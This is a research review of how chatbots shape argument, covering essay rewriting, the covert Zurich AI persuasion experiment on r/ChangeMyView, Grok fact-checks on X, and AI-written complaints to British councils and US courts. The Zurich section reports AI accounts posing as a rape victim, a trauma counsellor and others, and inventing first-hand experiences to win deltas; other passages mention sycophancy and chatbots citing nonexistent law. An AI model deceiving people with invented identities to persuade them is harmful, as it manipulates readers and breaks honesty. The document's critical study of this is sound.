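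A chatbot can also add viewpoints to each person's text while making different people's texts more alike. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College. Another model then scored each essay from 1 to 5 on how many viewpoints it covered and how well it integrated them. The average rose from 1.62 to 3.43 when the instructions asked for counterarguments and rebuttals. But the essays also became much more alike in how they connected their points, with the variance in those scores falling by 68–78%.

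Inoshita and colleagues say that AI diversified the essays' perspectives, because the viewpoint scores spread out more under all three of their instructions. But the scores measure how many viewpoints an essay has, not which ones. If AI adds the same two counterarguments to every student's essay, each essay becomes broader, but the class has hardly anything new to discuss.

Chess offers a real example of the same trade-off between individual improvement and collective variety. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved but converged on similar openings. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that collective variety fell as more of a population used AI, even as individual work improved.

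AI-generated text is already common in some places. In a sample of more than five million web pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that nearly 25% contained AI-generated text by August 2026. In newspaper opinion sections, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found almost no sign of it among veteran columnists. Most of the opinion writers it flagged were occasional contributors, and the heaviest users included politicians, executives and scientists. An editor might invite people like these to a debate like those in the New York Times. If they let chatbots choose their arguments, five contributors may offer fewer than five distinct opinions.

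## Observations of online platforms: Reddit and X

Unlike nearly everyone in the experiments described so far, the members of r/ChangeMyView didn't know they were taking part in research. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they give its author a delta (Δ). Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI accounts compete for deltas.

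### The Zurich experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' anonymous summary, describes four steps:

1. An LLM filtered out posts that called for knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. For personalized replies, a separate LLM first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had already earned deltas.
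3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an LLM judge chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. For comparison, they looked at people's direct replies to posts. Under the forum's rules, these replies must challenge the poster's view. A reply counted as successful if it earned a delta at any point in the discussion that followed.

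| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters made almost no difference to how persuasive the replies were, although it was one of the things people later objected to most. Training on successful comments seems to have made replies less persuasive, but those replies all came from a single model, while the other two kinds came from three models.

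The human figure is easy to beat because it includes every offhand reply, whereas the AI posted only the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also made a fairer comparison with people who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. Generic AI replies had a higher success rate than about 98% of these people and about 96% of the experts among them, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

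The missing posts are a more serious problem. The researchers dropped more than half of the posts their accounts had answered, and they don't say whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline. People who delete their posts have probably awarded few deltas, so dropping those posts only from the AI's sample would raise its rate relative to the human one. But even if none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would still be about 6.6% (assuming the three groups were of similar size), more than twice the human rate.

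The AI therefore probably earned more deltas than people usually do, but it is less certain how much persuasion a delta represents. People come to the forum to have their views challenged, and they can award a delta when they concede only a minor point. Nobody checked months later whether they still held their new views, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of AI conversations wore off within months.

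### Invented identities and experiences

The AI accounts also used false identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

Reddit later let the moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an LLM to label all 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity of its own in 43% of the comments and referred to an identity of the person it was answering in 46%. About 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience.

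A chatbot has no first-hand experience, so if the labels are right, nearly a thousand comments relied partly on invented experiences. Many of these were mundane. One comment warned that the poster's view amounted to an intellectual aristocracy. The commenter claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. A reader can't check such a claim and will usually accept it as first-hand testimony.

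Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 93% of the comments disagreed with the poster and 73% conceded something. They conclude that the AI was more adversarial than human commenters and relied more on authority. But the forum requires direct replies to disagree, and the released comments aren't labeled by reply type. The human figures also come from earlier studies, not from the same threads. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't, so their study doesn't establish which of the AI's tactics worked.

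If invented experiences won many of the deltas, people who use a chatbot as an honest proxy shouldn't expect the same success. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, provide some evidence that AI can do well without a false identity. They gave three older LLMs posts from r/ChangeMyView written before 2016, and told each model only that it had one chance to change the poster's view. In 83% of comparisons, paid raters thought the AI's reply more likely to succeed than a human comment that had earned a delta. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often with phrases like the one in the paper's title. However, the raters were guessing what would persuade somebody else, and they may reward politeness more than a poster would.

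Reports of the experiment's size differ because they count different things. The researchers' figure of 1,061 is the number of posts they had answered when they wrote their summary. The released archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, including some from four other Reddit forums. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* gives a total of more than 1,700. The summary probably left out some phases of the experiment, and the largest figure probably includes comments missing from the archive because Reddit had already removed the accounts. Follow-up replies can't explain much of the gap, since the archive has barely more than one comment per thread.

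### The moderators' objections

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished it, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They objected that the researchers had deceived members, profiled them without consent, and changed the study's design. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

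The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. That method is far less intrusive, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

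The university at first defended publication, saying that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, although its ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. Criticism then grew. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit began making legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The website Future Humanism reports that the university later announced that the study would not be published. Other researchers therefore have only the short summary, which can't settle the question about deleted posts.

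Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, another researcher quoted by Retraction Watch, worried that forum members might stop arguing in earnest if they can't trust that they are talking to people. In Møller and colleagues' discussion groups, participants suspected others of pasting AI text far more than it actually happened. But the Zurich researchers reported that nobody had ever questioned whether their comments came from AI. Reddit had removed some of their accounts for breaking its terms of service, though not necessarily because anyone recognised the writing as AI-generated.

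### Political discussion before and after ChatGPT

Most AI text on forums comes from ordinary users, who rarely label it. In one exception, during the fight over electing a Speaker of the House, a user on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, introduced a comment as "ChatGPT's take on what Republicans should be thinking" and left in the chatbot's closing offer of more information.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for the effects of such use across the whole forum. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and the three months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

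effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

The researchers measured political slant by comparing users' phrases with those of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). If conservatives' average score rose by 0.001 in the first winter and by 0.004 in the second, the method would treat the first rise as normal for the season and attribute the additional 0.003 in the second to ChatGPT.

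Comments by liberal-leaning users moved further left and those by conservative-leaning users further right, each by about 0.003. Hostility fell by about 0.004. Toxicity, which runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.173, fell by about 0.002. Wang and colleagues call the change in slant substantial because it would move the median comment on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But such a small shift could do this only because the scores are bunched closely together. The shift is 0.15% of the full scale, and a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

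The measure picks up topics as well as opinions. "Gun violence" counts as a liberal phrase and "illegal immigrants" as a conservative one, so a comment arguing that fears about illegal immigrants are exaggerated may score as conservative.

The changes can be attributed to ChatGPT only if the two winters would otherwise have been alike. The United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022 and none the year before, so people may have calmed down because the campaign was over. Wang and colleagues tested for other causes by treating ChatGPT as if it had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no similar polarization. This makes the election a less likely explanation for the change in slant, but the tests don't address the fall in hostility. With the date moved back six months, less active users shifted in the opposite direction, which suggests that slant also changes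 for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

Differences between users give some support to the idea that ChatGPT played a role. After its release, less active users began to write longer and more predictable comments, as one would expect if they were using a chatbot, and most of the polarization came from them. But hostility fell more among active users, who showed far fewer signs of using one, and it also fell in comments the researchers classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms. The end of a campaign would also have affected everyone, whether or not they used a chatbot.

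The classification is weak. It uses a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and labels the 30% of comments with the lowest human scores "AI-assisted". On average, the detector gave a comment a 28.6% chance of being human, even though three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT. Many of the "AI-assisted" comments must be long, conventional ones written by people.

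Replies in this group tended to move towards the politics of the posts they answered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. But the user is the person replying, so a sycophantic chatbot should support that person's view, not their opponent's. When football fans pasted an opponent's post into ChatGPT and asked for a rebuttal, it wrote one. Sycophancy would better explain the shift among people who pasted in a post and asked for a reply without saying what they thought of it.

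The study is reasonable evidence that r/politics became slightly more partisan and slightly more polite that winter, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the change.

### How much forum argument AI writes

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), a more careful study of AI text on Reddit, examined 223,775 comments from 149 communities. After ChatGPT's release, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. This comparison doesn't measure the overall share of AI comments, which could have risen in both groups. Also, one of the study's two detectors reliably recognised comments by only one LLM, GPT-4o.

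To estimate the overall share, researchers need to know how often a detector makes mistakes on comments of the same kind. They can then correct the share it flags:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

An estimate of how many comments on a forum are AI-written means little without an error rate measured on short comments from similar forums. Suppose a detector flags 8% of a forum's comments, catches 60% of AI comments and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The estimated AI share is 5.5%, but if the detector actually flags 7% of human comments, the estimate falls to 1.9%. Such uncertainty is hard to avoid on a forum like r/politics, where detectors have an average of only 34 words per comment to analyze.

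### Why people summon Grok

Grok replies under its own name on X, so its contributions can be identified without an AI detector. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025, just after X let users bring Grok into threads. They used another LLM to sort the requests by purpose.

| Purpose | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
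| Information | 36.6% | "Who is in this picture?" |
| Verification | 17.8% | "Is this true?" |
| Debate | 12.5% | "Who is right?" |
| Humour | 9.9% | "Based on my posts, roast me" |
| Explanation or translation | 4.4% | "Explain this post" |
| Harassment | 0.4% | "Define woke for this idiot" |

(The rest were mostly casual chat, requests for images and messages that fitted no category.)

Debate here means challenging somebody's view or looking for arguments to support one's own. It made up 18.6% of requests from people who used Grok more than once, compared with 10.3% from those who used it only once.

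These figures probably understate how often people use Grok in disputes. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and "Is this true?" can be a sincere question or an accusation of lying. *@GrokSet* (2026), which looked at the subjects of whole conversations, concludes that users often ask Grok to arbitrate polarized debates and rarely ask neutral questions.

Grok usually joins a thread late, and few people see its replies. The median request came 5.2 hours after the thread began. Grok then answered in under three minutes, but its median reply had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. With so few readers, a summoned bot neither settles the dispute nor starts a new one in most threads.

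### Grok and personal attacks

People might also summon Grok to avoid abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made through Grok with 50 that they wrote themselves, on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the corrections made through Grok had.

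The gap is striking, but the sampling may account for much of it. The study included only corrections that had received at least one reply. For a direct correction, that generally means another person saw it and cared enough to respond. For a correction that tagged Grok, the only reply could have been the bot's automatic answer. Some of those corrections may have drawn no abuse because almost nobody read them.

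The comparison is also uneven because some people in the Grok group only asked whether a claim was true, which gave an opponent less to attack than calling it false. Insults aimed at Grok's answer wouldn't count, since they weren't directed at the person who summoned it. A fairer comparison would match corrections by how many people saw them and how bluntly they contradicted the claim.

### Whether Grok settles disputes

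Fact-checking is a large part of what Grok does. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, "Is this true" was the most common message people sent it in its first six months on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot users could tag.

Someone who calls on Grok to embarrass an opponent may find that it judges the opponent's post true. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of a sample of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones, so Grok wasn't just approving or rejecting everything. About a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained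 no question, but excluding them raised the "true" share only to 53.2%.

Users who call on Grok in an argument can't be sure it will agree with them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a man who posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport during the war in June 2025, insisted it was real and challenged people to check it with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, it contradicted him. By then the video had already reached more people than a correction in the replies was likely to reach, and it eventually passed 6.8 million views.

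This independence makes Grok more like a witness than a proxy, and it could make its answers worth accepting. X's main alternative is Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections, but only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had a visible note. X also doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate, so someone whose true post is disputed can get public confirmation from Grok but not from the volunteers.

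But Grok's answers often give the losing side little reason to accept them. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% cited no evidence. Without a named source or link, an opponent who doubts the answer has no specific source to check.

Better accuracy alone may not make people accept a chatbot's verdict. According to Wack and Warren, an updated version of Renault and colleagues' study compared Grok 3 with professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If professionals often disagree about such posts, either person in an argument can easily find grounds to reject a verdict.

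People on opposing sides may also consult different chatbots. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a quarrel over photographs in which one user accused another of sharing fakes and posted a screenshot of Grok's answer as proof. The answer stated only that a reverse image search couldn't find the exact source. In another answer, Grok dated the pictures to the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, and an influencer cited ChatGPT for the same claim.

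In an Indian dispute reported by The Quint, a user asked Grok to check a post comparing the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Grok backed the post, saying there was "no agenda, just numbers talking". Another user asked Perplexity, which also backed it, but Perplexity's answer changed when somebody reworded the question. Yet another user knew enough to write a more detailed prompt, and the response made the most useful point in the dispute, warning that the survey behind the figures might not support a direct comparison.

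## Case reports from public bodies: AI-written complaints and objections

A council can't ignore an AI-written complaint the way users of Reddit or X can ignore an AI-written post. British public authorities must also answer any valid freedom of information (FOI) request, and planning officers must consider objections regardless of how people wrote them. By autumn 2026, many of these bodies were blaming chatbots for their growing workloads. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, published on 9 November, describes councils and caseworkers struggling with an "AI clog" of more and longer complaints.

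### What British bodies counted and what they noticed

Few of the British reports count AI-written texts, but Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* describes an AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. It also reports that FOI requests grew by 6% at Telford and Wrekin council and 7% at Merton. These increases are modest, and the figures include requests that people wrote themselves.

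The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports a much larger increase. The Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints about English councils in 2025–26, 33% more than the year before. The announcement attributes this to a growing gap between what residents expect and what councils provide, and doesn't mention AI. But the Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, told Peters of an increase in complaints that "may well have made use of AI". Both explanations could be true, since a family waiting for special needs support has a reason to complain and a chatbot makes complaining easier.

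Other reports rest on staff impressions. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted messages to Newport City Council. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that social services in Rhondda Cynon Taf noticed more complaints that had probably been written with AI's help. Officers are more likely to recognise AI use in a complaint that cites a foreign statute than in one where a chatbot only tidied the grammar. They may therefore underestimate how many people use AI and overestimate how badly those people use it.

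There is even less evidence about MPs' offices. The charity mySociety runs websites for contacting politicians and requesting information. Its *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) lists letters to elected representatives as one kind of contact that AI makes easier. That is a reason to expect MPs to receive more letters, but it doesn't show that they have.

### More requests and more complex ones

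In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

One study used LLMs to search 12 countries for cases of AI changing demand for public services, with a human reviewer making the final decisions. A case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source attributing the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified. Requests increased in both number and complexity in half of these, only in complexity in 40%, and only in number in 10%. Increased complexity may be the more common finding partly because staff can recognise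 an AI-written letter, whereas a rise in numbers has many possible causes.

Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. But Schmitz and colleagues can't say how common flooding is, because they looked only for cases where it occurred, and just 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity. In the paper itself, Schmitz and colleagues find the strain moderate so far and expect governments to cope, but they worry that governments will do so with fees and other barriers that shut people out.

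In US federal courts, both the number of cases involving people without lawyers and the number of docket entries per case have grown. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of these cases. By mid-2025, the number of entries per court was 158% above its average before ChatGPT. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases per court had risen by about 87%.

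### The cost to each side

Suppose a council's complaints officers have 75 hours a week between them. Before chatbots, residents send 60 complaints a week. Each takes two hours to write and one hour to answer. A chatbot cuts the writing time to ten minutes. The table shows the effect on the council if the number of complaints rises by half, if each one takes half as long again to answer, or if both happen. (All the figures are invented.)

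| Situation | Complaints per week | Minutes to answer each | Staff hours needed | Complaints added to the backlog each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| More complaints | 90 | 60 | 90 | 15 |
| More complex complaints | 60 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 90 | 90 | 135 | 40 |

When both happen, the total time residents spend writing falls from 120 hours a week to 15, while the council's work more than doubles. Replies add to the council's work. Amardeep Gill, a lawyer who works with the public sector, described to Peters "an endless cycle of back and forth" on some complaints. Each round may take the resident a few minutes and the officer another hour.

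Complaints can grow in complexity or in number, and the remedies differ because limiting one doesn't affect the other. If complaints have only become more complex, a word limit that brings the answering time back to an hour clears the backlog. It does nothing if the complaints were already short and there are now more of them. A cap on complaints per person helps if a few people are sending dozens, but not if thirty new people send one each. A council facing both problems would still fall behind if it fixed only one.

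When a letter took an evening to write, a council that received fifty letters about a dangerous crossing could also infer that fifty people cared enough to give up an evening. A letter written in ten minutes with a chatbot is much weaker evidence of concern. Officers often can't tell which letters took an evening, so people who still spend that long lose some of the credit for it.

Effort was never a fair measure of how much people cared. Writing a letter is harder for someone with two jobs or limited English, so their silence didn't mean they were indifferent. mySociety describes this as rationing through friction, where fewer people take part because they think the process needs time or expertise. Removing the friction makes each letter a weaker signal of concern, but it also lets the council hear from people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

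### False law and missing details

Staff spend much of the extra time it takes to answer AI-written requests working out what the person wants. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates FOI in most of the UK, reports in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that staff told it these requests can be very long and repetitive, include unrelated comments, and ask for more than the requester needs. Some may also cite ICO decisions or case law that don't exist.

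Complaints can also cite real laws that don't apply locally. *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the Welsh county council found complaints citing laws that apply in England or further afield. *AI in the courtroom*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes claims against schools and councils that look formidable but often fail to show that the alleged breach caused any damage. The firm advises schools and councils, so it sees such claims from the defendants' side.

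A complaint that contains errors may still rest on a real grievance, as when a tenant with a leaking roof cites the wrong housing act. The ICO advises that a request with mistakes in it can still be valid, as it could before chatbots, and that staff should politely correct the mistakes.

A chatbot can weaken a complaint more by leaving out details than by adding errors. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns that AI can hide a person's vulnerabilities and what matters to them. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly found that LLM edits make essays less personal. If a tenant's child has asthma, one sentence about that may do more to get the roof repaired than a page of housing law.

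### People who couldn't complain before

Clarke told Peters that AI can open up the complaints process to people who struggle to put their concerns into words. The Ombudsman's results suggest many complaints are justified. In 2025–26 it upheld 3,707 of the 4,335 complaints it investigated, or 86%, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*. However, the Ombudsman selected these complaints for investigation, and they may be much stronger than the rest.

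The year before, it had upheld 3,665 of 4,441, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. Complaints received therefore rose by a third, while complaints upheld rose by about 1%, though the two reports may not count in quite the same way. This doesn't show that the additional complaints were baseless, because the Ombudsman investigated slightly fewer than before and received about 5,600 more than it decided. When capacity is fixed, a chatbot that helps one person complain can make everyone else wait longer.

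Between 2005 and 2022, people without lawyers were involved in about 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 by May. The increase came mainly in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing a clear complaint is much of the work. It was negligible in areas such as patent law, where litigants need expertise throughout the case.

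Some of these people might otherwise have hired lawyers, but probably not most. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the number of cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3% between 2019 and 2025, or about 6,300 cases. The number with at least one self-represented party rose by 62%, or about 15,800. Even if the entire drop in cases with lawyers on both sides came from people choosing to represent themselves, it would explain less than half of the increase.

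Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy agree that they haven't identified a causal effect, because chatbots became available to everyone at once. But they ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, and the share it flagged grew from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector flagged only one complaint from before ChatGPT.

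AI-written text alone may not account for the rise in filings by people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, checked their complaints for signs of AI, mostly patterns of vocabulary and sentence length. The share with strong signs was about 10 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before, but about 35% of self-represented plaintiffs' filings in that period were beyond the number expected from the earlier average. Chatbots may also have helped in ways that don't show in the text, such as telling people they had a claim, or something else may have contributed.

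Cohen-Sasson also compared outcomes. The table covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release in civil rights and some other statutory cases. It excludes complaints on standard court forms, where AI is harder to detect.

| Measure | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiffs appearing in the data for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% |
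| Plaintiffs with a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Finished cases that the court dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff wins, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

(The differences in fee waivers and wins could easily be chance. Only 47 of the flagged cases had a clear judgment.)

The complaints flagged for signs of AI cited more law but did not win more often. They were dismissed more often, but this may be partly due to timing. The share of flagged complaints grew steadily, so they are newer on average, and a new case that has already finished is more likely to have ended in a quick dismissal. To allow for this, Shah and Levy gave every case the same amount of time to finish, and they found little change in how self-represented cases ended. Chatbots therefore don't seem to have improved people's chances, but whether they have hurt those chances is less clear.

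Cohen-Sasson points out that more filings should produce more wins in total, even if the chance of winning stays the same. Some people also value having a court hear them at all. But victories remain "very, very, very rare", as Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. A chatbot would serve someone with a hopeless case better by advising against it than by letting them pay the $405 filing fee and spend months on it.

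It is also unclear how many of the new litigants are poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. The first-time filers are consistent with the hope that AI brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away, but neither study measured fluency in English or confidence, two of the main things a chatbot might help with.

### Assisted and fabricated comments

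Comments in a public consultation are easier to fake than complaints to a court or an ombudsman, because anyone can comment, while a complainant usually has a case of their own. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had generated 7.7 million of them under invented names, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions more in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it.

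Public bodies received computer-generated comments years before ChatGPT, and better chatbots mainly make them harder to recognise. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Balla and colleagues on "mass, computer-generated, and malattributed comments", three categories that can overlap but raise different problems. If ten thousand people sign the same letter, they have submitted mass comments, but they may all mean what they signed. A comment is malattributed if the named person didn't send it, even if a human wrote it.

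An AI-written comment is assisted if a real person holds the view and chose to submit it, and fabricated if not. An AI-text detector can't distinguish the two, since a chatbot may have written both. An agency has to check the person instead, for instance by emailing them or requiring a verified identity. We can't tell from the number of objections in Manchester, 1,588, how many residents were behind them.

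Whether a commenter is real matters less if an agency considers only the arguments. American agencies are supposed to respond to the significant points in comments, not count the comments like votes, so a good objection is worth considering even if its author is fictitious. But a fabricated comment can also contain fabricated evidence. A claim that a new rule would close the commenter's clinic, for example, is testimony, and it is worthless if neither the commenter nor the clinic exists.

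### Limits, forms, summaries and warnings

Unlike an online community, a public body can rarely ban AI-written submissions. The easiest response is a warning. The ICO's warning, written for public bodies to put on their websites, asks people to check that a request is short, accurate and limited to what they want. Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* repeats it almost word for word. Ombudsman Western Australia's *Using AI to Write Complaints* asks people to use their own words if they can and offers help by phone. The phone help is probably more useful than the warning, since many people use chatbots because they find writing hard.

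Deborah Evans of Lawyers in Local Government told Peters that many English councils are considering a fixed word count or asking residents to explain their complaint aloud. Barnet may ask for a shorter version before it starts work on a complaint. These measures deal with length, but they can penalise the wrong people. Someone writing unaided may struggle to cut a complaint to 500 words, which a chatbot can do in seconds. A phone call shows whether the person understands the complaint, but it may exclude people who are deaf or anxious. A form with fields for what happened, when, and what the person wants done would help officers find the facts without requiring anyone to write well.

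Governments have also tried to reduce the number of requests. Australia considered reintroducing FOI fees, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation. Fees work quickly but deter poor people most. A more precise Dutch reform stopped companies that file objections to property valuations on behalf of owners from collecting fees on certain types of request, while leaving owners free to object themselves. The ICO notes that existing British law allows authorities to refuse repeated requests, requests intended only to disrupt, and in some cases a high volume of requests from an organised campaign.

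Public bodies are also using AI. They introduced AI tools in response to the surge in 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases. About 40 British schools use an AI-assisted tool to handle complaints, according to Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*. This can reduce the work of reading and drafting, but Evans said that using AI to respond "doesn't necessarily work". If a parent and a head teacher exchange chatbot letters, they may both save time but never discuss what went wrong.

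mySociety prefers remedies that turn many private requests into one public benefit. The ICO, whose stated aim in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) is to keep information accessible and FOI services workable, suggests using AI to help publish records that people often ask for. Planning officers could likewise group objections by their grounds and answer each ground once. Since chatbots tend to give people the same arguments, much of the grouping should be easy. But an AI summary of 1,588 objections on traffic and noise would also have to keep the one letter that mentions the flooding culvert.

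## Rules against outsourced reasoning, and the reasons given for them

A council has to deal with every objection it receives, but an online community can refuse AI-written text, and several now restrict it. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes LinkedIn's action in November as the latest step in a continuing fight. The communities below chose very different rules, but nearly all the rules regulate who wrote the words, so someone who gets a whole argument from a chatbot and retypes it breaks hardly any of them.

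### Bans, blocks, labels and hidden comments

Hacker News has the strictest rule. Its guidelines read, "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The moderator dang had written earlier that the site had never allowed generated comments, even before ChatGPT. He was reluctant to add this to the guidelines because he thought that it arguably followed from the existing ones, that the technology was changing quickly, and that users were handling the problem well. The site added the rule in March 2026.

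The ban on editing goes furthest, because it covers even a comment whose writer thought of every reason and asked a chatbot only to tidy the English. The stated reason is that people come to the site to talk to other people, which would rule out even a brilliant AI comment. The user embedding-shape had made the same point when asking whether to forbid pasted chatbot answers.

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, also changed its policy in March 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced that "'LLM output' must go into the new LLM content blocks", which name the model. LLM output includes text an LLM wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text a person wrote but an LLM substantially revised. It doesn't include human-written text that an LLM lightly edited, or human-written text whose facts and arguments came from research with an LLM. The research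 exemption doesn't apply if the writer borrows whole phrases from the LLM, but borrowing single terms is allowed.

LessWrong's earlier rule, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, required writers who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, vouch for everything in the post, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the style condition amounted to a ban, which the moderators admit they enforced very inconsistently on established users.

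Under a part of the old policy that still applies, an AI agent may post only in collaboration with a person who puts real thought into the text and vouches for it. The exception is an agent with little-known information that it has carefully concluded would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

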